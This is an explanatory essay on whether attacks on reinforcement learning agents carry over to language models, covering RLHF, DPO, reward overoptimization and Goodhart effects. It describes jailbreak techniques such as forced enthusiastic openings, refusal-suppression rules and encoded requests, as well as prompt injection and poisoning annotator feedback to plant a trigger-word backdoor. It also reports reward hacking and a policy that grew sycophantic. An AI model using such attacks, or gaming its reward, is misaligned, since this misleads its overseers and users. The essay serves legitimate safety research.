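# Do attacks on reinforcement learning agents carry over to prompt attacks and corrupted human feedback in language models?

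## Agents, language models and the attacks at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward the next time. Researchers have trained such systems, called agents, to play Go and StarCraft and to control robots. Agents can fail badly when someone deliberately attacks them. An early demonstration, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), tampered with the images that reached agents playing four Atari games. Agents from all three training algorithms were vulnerable, though two of the algorithms seemed to produce agents that were harder to disrupt.

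Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also trained with reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text from the web. For part of that training, people provide the reward by comparing two answers and picking the better one. Language models also fail under attack. A user can word a request so that the model gives an answer it learned to refuse, a stranger can hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, and a dishonest annotator can pick the worse answer on purpose. These attacks resemble those on agents, but whether they are the same is harder to settle, partly because the two fields describe their systems in different terms. The Markov decision process gives them a common vocabulary.

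### A robot in a corridor

A robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, has to reach a charger in cell 4. Its state $s$ is the cell it is in, and its actions are to roll one cell left or right. A transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the robot lands in cell $s'$ after taking action $a$ in cell $s$; on a clean floor these probabilities are all 0 or 1. The reward is 1 for reaching the charger, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other move. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how the robot reached the present state.

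A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. A good policy here rolls right in cells 1, 2 and 3 and left in cell 5. In anything larger than a corridor the policy is usually a neural network. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the good policy, cells 3 and 5 are each worth 1, cell 2 is worth 0.9 and cell 1 is worth 0.81. The general rule is the Bellman equation:

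$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr)$$

The robot, however, has no direct access to its cell number. It has a floor sensor, whose readings are called observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of attacks on agents, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) treat this as the general case, a partially observable MDP. An observation function gives the probability of each reading in each state, and the policy chooses actions based on these readings. Suppose someone rigs the sensor to read 5 whenever the robot is in cell 3. The robot rolls left to cell 2, gets a true reading there, rolls right to cell 3, and repeats this forever. The value of cells 1, 2 and 3 falls to zero, although the corridor and the policy are unchanged.

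Greasing the floor in cell 3 would also strand the robot, because its wheels would spin even though its sensor was accurate. Schott and colleagues separate the two cases because a false observation matters only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a change to the transitions alters everything that follows, whatever the agent decides.

### A language model as a policy, at three scales

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so it is already a policy. What counts as a state and an action depends on the level of detail at which we describe the model.

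At the finest scale, each token is an action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *From r to Q*. The state is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The response receives a single score, when it ends.

One can also treat a whole response as a single action. Each episode then has one prompt, one response and one score, which makes it a contextual bandit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call this a "degenerate" MDP because its horizon is a single step. The model's action therefore cannot lead it into a worse state later. This is the usual framing for training on human preferences, but as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out, the standard method learns its scores from whole responses and then optimizes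 token by token.

The third scale is the conversation, with each of the model's turns as one action. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the dialogue so far, and the next state adds the model's reply and the user's next message. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses much the same setup for agents that deal with customers. At this scale, the next state again depends on chance and other people, since the model doesn't control what the user writes. Planning also matters again. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller whose opening price looks too high by itself but turns out to be a good start to the negotiation. An attacker's opening message could likewise look harmless by itself.

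A language model that can search the web or run commands resembles the robot even more closely. Zhang and colleagues treat such systems as acting over many steps with only a partial view of the world. In their account, the systems act either by producing text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, or by making tool calls, which can fetch information or change something.

The formalism of reinforcement learning fits language models well at every scale. Because it fits every language model, however it was trained, the fit alone cannot show that language models break for the same reasons agents do. Even a model trained only to predict web text, with no reinforcement learning, is a policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any language model is optimal for some reward function at the token scale, though that function may be badly behaved.

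### From human comparisons to a trained model

The designer could write down the reward for the corridor, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the recipe that became standard for chatbots.

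Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has learned to continue web text trains on examples of good answers. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The resulting model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Repeating this for many prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT) produces a set of comparisons.

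A comparison is not yet a reward. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that people tend to choose the higher-scoring one, with some noise:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

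Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change it.

The reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with a new output that produces one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing, for each comparison between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss

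$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

If the reward model already scores the better response two points above the worse one, a correctly labeled comparison widens the gap in training, and the slope of this loss at that point is about 0.12. If the label is flipped, the comparison narrows the gap instead, and the slope is about 0.88, roughly seven times as steep. The slope never exceeds 1, however wrong the label is.

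Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimization algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores. Left alone, this process would find odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

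$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\bigl(r(x,y)\bigr)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the answers the current model gives. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves the optimizer less room to raise the score.

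Companies no longer train their models by this method alone. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence that now includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That stage doesn't use human comparisons, so a corrupt annotator can influence only part of a current model's training.

### Removing the reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the policy on the comparisons directly, and the derivation takes only a few lines. The KL-penalized objective above has a known exact solution:

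$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula is useless as a way to find $\pi^{*}$. It can still be turned around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

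$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains the policy and no reward model. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

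averaged over the comparisons. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The loss has the same shape as the reward model's, with the log-ratio of policy to reference in place of the score. For an attacker the practical difference is the path that a false comparison takes. Under DPO it acts on the policy at once. Under RLHF it has to bend the reward model first, and the bent reward model then has to bend the policy.

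### Attacks on a finished system and attacks on its training

Security researchers sort attacks by when they happen, and the US standards institute's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the stage of the life cycle as one of its dimensions. An attack on a trained system changes its inputs but not its parameters, as with the rigged floor sensor. An attack on training changes what the system learns. If someone had falsely rewarded the robot for reaching cell 1 during training, it would have learned to roll left and kept doing so after the false rewards stopped. Falsifying rewards after training has no effect because, as Schott and colleagues note, an agent uses the reward function only to learn.

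A prompt attack is text crafted to make a finished language model act against its developer's or user's intent. There are two kinds. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output that the model learned to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. (The OECD's summary of the American taxonomy uses the phrase "direct and indirect prompt injection"; the indirect kind is the third party's.) According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), attempts to reuse jailbreak methods for injection have had limited success. Making a model more willing to comply does not ensure that it makes the specific tool call the attacker wants.

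An attacker who targets training falsifies the training data. Reward poisoning changes the rewards an agent learns from, and preference poisoning flips or adds comparisons. Either can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

| Attack on an agent | Nearest counterpart in a language model | When it happens | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
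| Altering an observation | Crafting a prompt | After training | Text often has no true state behind it, and no natural limit on the size of the change |
| Moving as an opponent | Taking a hostile turn in a conversation | After training | A conversation is not a zero-sum game, and all its turns end up in one text |
| Falsifying a reward | Flipping or adding a comparison | During training | A comparison gives an order without an amount |
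| Planting a trigger in observations | Planting a trigger in prompts | Planted in training, used afterwards | An annotator does not choose what the model writes |

The first pairing is the one people make most readily, but the two kinds of attack differ in important ways. When the sensor reads 5 while the robot is in cell 3, the sensor is wrong about where the robot is. A jailbreak involves no such error, because the user did write those words, and on the token scale the words are the state. Attacks on observations also usually have a budget that keeps the altered input within a small distance of the original, so that a person would not notice the change to an image, for example, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can change every word.

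Prompt injection is closer in one respect, since the user's task stays fixed while an outsider alters part of what the model reads. But the web page does contain the planted text, so the model receives an accurate view of an altered world. This puts injection partway toward the table's second row. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction for agents in *Adversarial Policies*. They argued that an attacker usually cannot edit another agent's observations, but can act in the shared world to produce natural observations that mislead it.

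Their experiments used simulated humanoid robots in two-player games, where one side's loss is the other's gain and the victims had trained against opponents from the start. Preference training for language models, by contrast, has mostly used single responses. In a sense, the second row could also be a case of the first, because a hostile twenty-turn conversation is, as a sequence of tokens, one long prompt. It would take experiments to find out whether the turns add anything.

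The literature blurs the distinction between rewards and comparisons. *RLHFPoison* (2023) flips preference labels and calls the result a reward poisoning attack. The name is fair to the extent that the labels determine the reward. But an attacker can make a falsified reward as large as they like, unless the designer caps it. A falsified comparison records only which response is preferred, so it has the limited influence worked out above. The annotator also influences the policy less directly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, stress that once the reinforcement learning stage begins, the reward model does the scoring and the annotator has no further input.

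Triggers are the closest match of the four. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one, hoping that the finished model will obey anyone who types the word. An image patch that sets off a planted behaviour in a game-playing agent works the same way. The attacker's access again differs, because the annotator cannot pick the model's answers. Their design also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

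Some attacks on agents have no obvious counterpart among prompt attacks and corrupted feedback. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An attack on actions might change a motor command after the agent chooses it but before it reaches the motor. An attacker could alter a language model's tool calls in the same way, but not through a prompt or a false comparison in the human feedback.

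### What "carrying over" can mean

People who say that attacks on agents carry over to language models may be making any of five claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The most ambitious claim is that the failures of agents and language models have the *same cause*. Schott and colleagues attribute part of agents' vulnerability to neural networks in general, which react sharply to small changes in high-dimensional inputs. If this sensitivity also explains jailbreaks, the two do share a cause, but image classifiers share it too, so it isn't specific to reinforcement learning. A shared cause in reward-driven training would be more interesting but harder to establish.

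A second claim is that the *same attack methods* work on both, perhaps after some adaptation. This is easier to test, but it wouldn't show that the two fail for the same reason. A procedure that tries thousands of inputs and keeps the ones that do damage will work on almost any system an attacker can query.

The *same mathematics* may also describe both. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, state preference poisoning as an optimization problem that builds on earlier work about agents with numerical rewards. The attacker looks for the smallest set of false comparisons $D$ that, added to the honest data $\overline{D}$, brings the learner's policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$:

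$$\min_{D}\;|D|\quad\text{such that}\quad \bigl\|\pi^{\dagger}-\pi^{L}\bigr\|_{1}\le\epsilon,\qquad \pi^{L}=L(\overline{D}\cup D,\,\mu)$$

Here $L$ is the training method, RLHF or DPO, and $\mu$ is the reference policy. The theorems assume simple reward functions and policies, and an attacker who knows the whole environment and can produce a pair of responses that differ in any way the attack requires. Real models and annotators do not meet these assumptions.

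The same theorem could apply whether an attacker needs to control one comparison in twenty or one in a thousand, so the claim about *similar quantities* is a separate one. For anyone running an annotation programme, the poisoning rate (the share of the training data that the attacker controls) matters more than the form of the equation. Attacks on finished systems involve other quantities, such as the number of queries or conversational turns.

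Finally, the *same defences* might help. The standard defence for agents is adversarial training, in which the agent practises against an attacker searching for its worst case. Some defences can carry over without a shared cause. For example, screening annotators for honesty would protect both a language model and a robot that learn from human comparisons, even if the two went wrong for unrelated reasons. Even where the cause is shared, adversarial training may not carry over, because for agents it generally relies on a set of permitted disturbances, such as a limit on sensor error or floor friction, and there is no agreed list of the things a person might type.

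## Three views on whether the vulnerabilities carry over

One view is that agents and language models share a weakness that affects every learned system. A second view, which concerns only feedback, is that the usual way of training language models reduces the effect of small amounts of false feedback. The third is that language models have a weakness of their own, because they follow instructions they find in their input.

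### A shared weakness

In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the example of a classifier that recognizes a tabby cat with 88% confidence but labels the altered picture guacamole with 99% confidence. By Carlini's count, researchers wrote over nine thousand papers on this problem in ten years and made very limited progress. On a standard benchmark of small images, the best defences improved until about 2020 and then levelled off.

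Carlini sees the same problem in chatbots. A model that refuses a dangerous question looks safe on ordinary inputs, but there are countless other ways to ask, and an attacker needs only one that works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put the view most bluntly in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where they call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. They also complain that the field has forgotten its own lessons, since most people who propose defences for language models test them on a fixed list of old attacks. When they tuned their attacks to each of twelve such defences, most of the defences failed.

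The link to reinforcement learning comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued in March 2023 that a moderately resourced attacker can probably exploit every current system that does anything non-trivial. The main example is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Gleave and others trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. Go programs should be hard to attack because they are trained to withstand opponents and search ahead before they move. Language models are far more general than KataGo, and they too remained exploitable after training against attacks. So neither great skill nor generality seems to make a system robust by itself.

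If this view is right, language models should keep failing on worst-case inputs as they become more capable, and attackers who know how a defence works should be able to break it. The search methods that work against agents should also work against language models once adapted to text. Supporters of this view admit that the adaptation is hard. Someone attacking an image classifier only needs to produce a wrong label and can approach it in small steps. Carlini points out that nobody has a formula for "gives instructions for building a bomb", and that text changes a whole token at a time. Nasr and colleagues concede that expert humans routinely outdo automated attacks on language models, whereas simple algorithms beat any human at fooling image classifiers.

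### The policy as an attacker on its reward model

Gleave's essay is mostly about an attack with no outside attacker. Many plans for making AI safe use one learned system to train or check another, as RLHF uses a reward model to train a policy. Because the reward model is a neural network, it will badly overrate some answers. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that score highly, so training rewards the policy for finding the overrated ones, and the policy ends up attacking its own reward model.

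This can happen even if the policy is neither clever nor malicious, because an ordinary optimization algorithm does the searching. Gleave therefore rates RLHF as high risk and imitation learning, where a model copies human demonstrations, as low to medium risk. A model that only copies has no score to inflate, but it has trouble getting much better than the people it copies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to compare a reward model's scores with the true quality of the answers, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. Instead, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized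 language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

The small reward model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. They used two ways of optimizing. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model likes best, and the other method is reinforcement learning:

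$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Setting each formula's slope to zero gives the best distance, which is $\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. According to the formulas, at twice the best distance for best-of-$n$, or about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning, the answers are only as good as they were before optimization, and beyond that they are worse.

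Random error in the reward model would not produce this fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, quality would rise half as fast as the score and never drop. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then write extremely long ones. The fall was smaller for larger reward models and for those trained on more comparisons.

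Whether this counts as an attack is debatable. Gao and colleagues said that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones, and today's models are far stronger. But later work ties the problem to adversarial robustness in particular. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models to withstand deliberate attacks and then used them for RLHF. The most heavily trained one was worse than the ordinary reward model at predicting held-out comparisons, yet it produced better policies. This is expected if the policy behaves like an attacker, because resistance to attack then matters more than average accuracy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy specifically to find flaws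 in a fixed reward model. A policy that learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded flattery directly.

### Does the KL penalty contain the problem?

A commenter on Gleave's essay objected that in ordinary RLHF, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy gives, and doesn't have to withstand every attack. The KL penalty keeps those answers close to familiar ones. When the policy does drift toward an exploit, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people judge, and their judgements correct the reward model. If the reward model is fragile, the developer just has to collect more comparisons. The commenter added that larger models already seem to need fewer comparisons.

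Gleave partly agreed and accepted that the KL penalty might be enough, but mainly replied that the number of comparisons could become enormous if people have to correct almost every exploit one at a time. Models were still vulnerable after years of being trained directly against attacks, and Gleave saw no reason why RLHF, which does this only as a by-product, should do better. The penalty is also least useful when developers most want to train hard, because a model has to move far from its starting point to outperform the people it learned from. By then, collecting new human judgements is too slow and expensive to keep up with the model.

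Gao and colleagues' results partly support each side. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving too far, but the answers at any given distance were no better than without it. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. They also calculated that if a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gold score should rise by $\beta d\log k$. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from ten to twenty. On this account repeated correction works, but each further gain of the same size takes more human labour than the one before.

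How well the penalty works also depends on how badly the reward model can err, because the penalty for making a rare answer more common is small. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a million tries, and training raises that to once in a hundred. This adds about 0.08 to the KL divergence. For an answer that the starting model gives once in a trillion tries, the same change adds about 0.22, less than three times as much for an answer a million times rarer. If the reward model overrates the rarest answers by large enough amounts, the policy can gain more reward from them than the penalty takes away, while staying close to the starting model.

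Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made this precise in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, a policy under a loose enough KL penalty can reach any level of true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which supports the commenter's view, but they caution that future sources of reward may not be.

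More recent work has put a number on how far it is safe to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. They proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, where it fitted closely. A developer should therefore set $K$ near $\log M$, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks exploitation. The logarithm is bad news for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with more feedback. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundred times the data buys a budget only half as large again.

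The penalty also has drawbacks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that it significantly reduces exploitation but limits what the policy can learn. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening the penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 because it kept the model close to the starting model's behavior when training would have led to better behavior. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a rival method did better than the penalty across several tasks. That method steers training toward regions where small changes to the model have little effect and the reward model tends to be more accurate.

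The commenter also suggested that DPO should remove the difficulty, since it has no reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would persist in a hidden form, because DPO starts from the same objective. Aouad and colleagues cite later work that supports this, having found the same rise and fall in quality without a reward model.

Overall, the objection succeeds for training that stays near the starting model, and Gleave's reply grows stronger the further developers want to go.

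### Why small amounts of false feedback might not matter

None of this implies that a dishonest annotator can do much harm. The policy exploits the reward model by trying huge numbers of answers and getting a score for each, whereas an annotator submits a limited number of labels and sees no scores. There are several reasons to expect those labels to affect a language model less than false rewards affect an agent that learns only from rewards.

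One is pretraining. The corridor robot learns only from its rewards, so if the rewards are false, everything it learns is false. A language model has been trained on much of the web before anyone compares two of its answers, and on one common account RLHF only selects among behaviours that are already there. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective illustrates this, since it reweights the starting model's answers by their reward. If false comparisons raise a bad answer's reward by twice the penalty's strength, the answer's odds relative to an unaffected alternative rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Odds of 1 to 10,000 become about 1 to 1,350, so the model still almost never gives the bad answer.

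Annotators' feedback reaches the policy only through the reward model, which is another obstacle to an attack. Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, where an attacker can write the answers the model learns to copy. In their experiment, corrupting the reward model took a much lower poisoning rate than corrupting the finished policy.

They also suggested that RLHF resists malicious feedback because it already has to tolerate the many labels that look wrong when honest annotators disagree about which answer is better. A reward model trained on honest data from Anthropic agreed with the recorded choices only 73% of the time, which Rando and Tramèr regard as a very strong result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer leads another by two points and 5% of labels are flipped at random, the apparent lead shrinks to about 1.7 points, so the better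 answer still scores higher. Aouad and colleagues likewise found that their scaling law kept its form when they added noise to the preferences.

This reasoning assumes that the false labels are random, but an attacker can put them all on one kind of prompt. Rando and Tramèr's attack puts them on prompts containing a secret word that honest annotators never use, so there are no honest labels on those prompts to counteract the false ones. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also points out that large networks can fit rare and mislabelled examples along with everything else, and can become unsafe after relatively little poisoned data.

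Pretraining can also help the attacker. Models learn from plenty of harmful text on the web, so an attacker only has to bring back something that safety training suppressed. Cui and colleagues describe a case study in which DPO taught a model to avoid producing toxic text but left its capacity to do so in place, and the researchers could easily reactivate it. The protection from pretraining also depends on how far false labels can move the reward. A shift of ten times the penalty's strength, instead of two, multiplies the odds of the bad answer by about 22,000, which makes it more likely than the alternative.

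The view is easy to test. If it is right, an attacker should have to corrupt a substantial share of the comparisons to change the finished model, the share needed should be smaller under DPO than under RLHF, and randomly chosen flips should do little harm. A successful attack that corrupted only a tiny share of the comparisons would be strong evidence against it.

### A weakness in following instructions

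A floor sensor reading of 5 can mislead the robot about where it is, but it can't contain an instruction, as text can. Cui and colleagues describe prompt injection as getting a model to treat data as an instruction. For example, someone asks for a translation of a sentence that happens to be a question, and the model answers the question. The ability to follow instructions makes the model useful, but it also lets a stranger redirect it. One of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues report presents the attacker's task as a required step toward finishing the user's own.

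The most influential account of jailbreaks, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), also starts from what is peculiar to language models. It distinguishes jailbreaks from attacks on image classifiers. An altered image makes a classifier commit an error, whereas a jailbreak brings out behavior the model is capable of but has learned to withhold. People can usually read and understand a jailbreak, and the same one often works for many requests. Wei and colleagues trace the weakness to two failures of safety training.

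They call one of these "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can ask the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. That instruction looks harmless, so the model complies. It is then unlikely to refuse, because refusals rarely follow such openings in its training text.

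Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The enthusiastic opening got on-topic answers to 7 of them, and a plain greeting in its place got 2. Rules forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 8, while the same rules reversed worked on none. The wording therefore mattered, as the account implies. But on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the enthusiastic opening never worked and the rules worked on only 5 requests. Because both models were closed, the researchers could not examine their internals to check the cause.

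The KL penalty, which protects the reward model and dilutes false feedback, contributes to the problem here. Wei and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's training objective includes both this penalty and a term that rewards predicting ordinary text. So even safety training sacrifices some safety to keep the model close to its starting point. A larger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict.

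The other failure is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can interpret some inputs that it hasn't been trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a standard computer encoding not normally used in conversation. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to about a third of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't interpret the text, so it was safer only because it was less capable. They therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

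Combining several such tricks worked on 30 of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and 26 for Claude. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each model. An attack counted as successful if the model answered on topic, regardless of the answer's quality. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to resist role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but this resistance did not protect it from other attacks.

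Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as the prominent hypothesis and tries to refine it, while noting that researchers still don't understand well why particular jailbreaks work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization again by combining techniques that a model resists when they are used individually.

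Language models can also be unusually exposed to outsiders during training. An agent that learns in a simulator usually gets its reward from a program that its developers control. A chatbot company may instead train its model on the ratings that users give in the chat window, so an attacker could corrupt the feedback without working as an annotator. Rando and Tramèr warn that companies already struggle to check the comparisons they pay for, and that automatically training on feedback from millions of untrusted users could make this worse.

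If the weakness is instruction-following, readable and persuasive prompts should work better than the meaningless strings that automated search often produces. Models that follow instructions better should also be easier to attack, unless their safety training improves to match. Agents that receive only images or sensor readings should have no equivalent weakness.

### Where the views part

These views conflict less than they appear to. The reward model can be easy for the policy to exploit even if a few dishonest annotators hardly affect the finished model, because the policy and the annotators have very different access to the reward model. Tramèr co-wrote both *The Attacker Moves Second* and the poisoning paper with Rando.

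The instruction-following account also overlaps with the idea of a shared weakness. Mismatched generalization resembles what Gao and colleagues saw in reward models, since in both cases a network fails on inputs unlike those it trained on. Agents fail this way as well. The other cause that Wei and colleagues propose, competing objectives, is harder to find in an agent that plays a game for a single score, so even if they are entirely right, only about half of their explanation is specific to language models.

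Real disagreements remain, and they concern things that researchers can measure.

| Point of disagreement | If the weakness is shared | If training blunts false feedback | If the weakness is instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failures | Learned networks fail on worst-case inputs in every domain | No claim about prompts | Models obey text in their input, and safety training covers too little of what they can do |
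| Methods of attack | Automated search works on both, once adapted to text | No claim about prompts | Persuasion in ordinary language works best |
| Many-step interaction | Attackers who plan several turns ahead gain an advantage | No claim about prompts | Extra turns help by adding persuasive text, so one long prompt may do as well |
| Amount of false feedback | A small, well-placed share is enough | The attacker needs a substantial share, and less under DPO than under RLHF | It matters most who can submit feedback |
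| Error and malice | Malice does far more damage, because it aims at the worst case | Training absorbs both at low rates | No clear prediction |
| Defences | Training against attacks helps until attackers adapt | Ordinary RLHF already gives some protection | Models need to separate instructions from data, and safety training has to grow with capability |

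## Attacks on what a trained agent observes

If language models share a weakness with trained agents, the evidence about agents should show what it is. Researchers have been attacking agents in earnest since 2017. Some of the failures they found come from the agents' neural networks, but others would occur without a network.

### The gradient-sign attack

The researchers behind *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* borrowed their method from work on image classifiers. Suppose an agent's preference for a bad action is a weighted sum of the pixel values it sees, $g(x)=w^{\top}x$, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker does the most damage by raising every pixel that has a positive weight and lowering every pixel that has a negative one:

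$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

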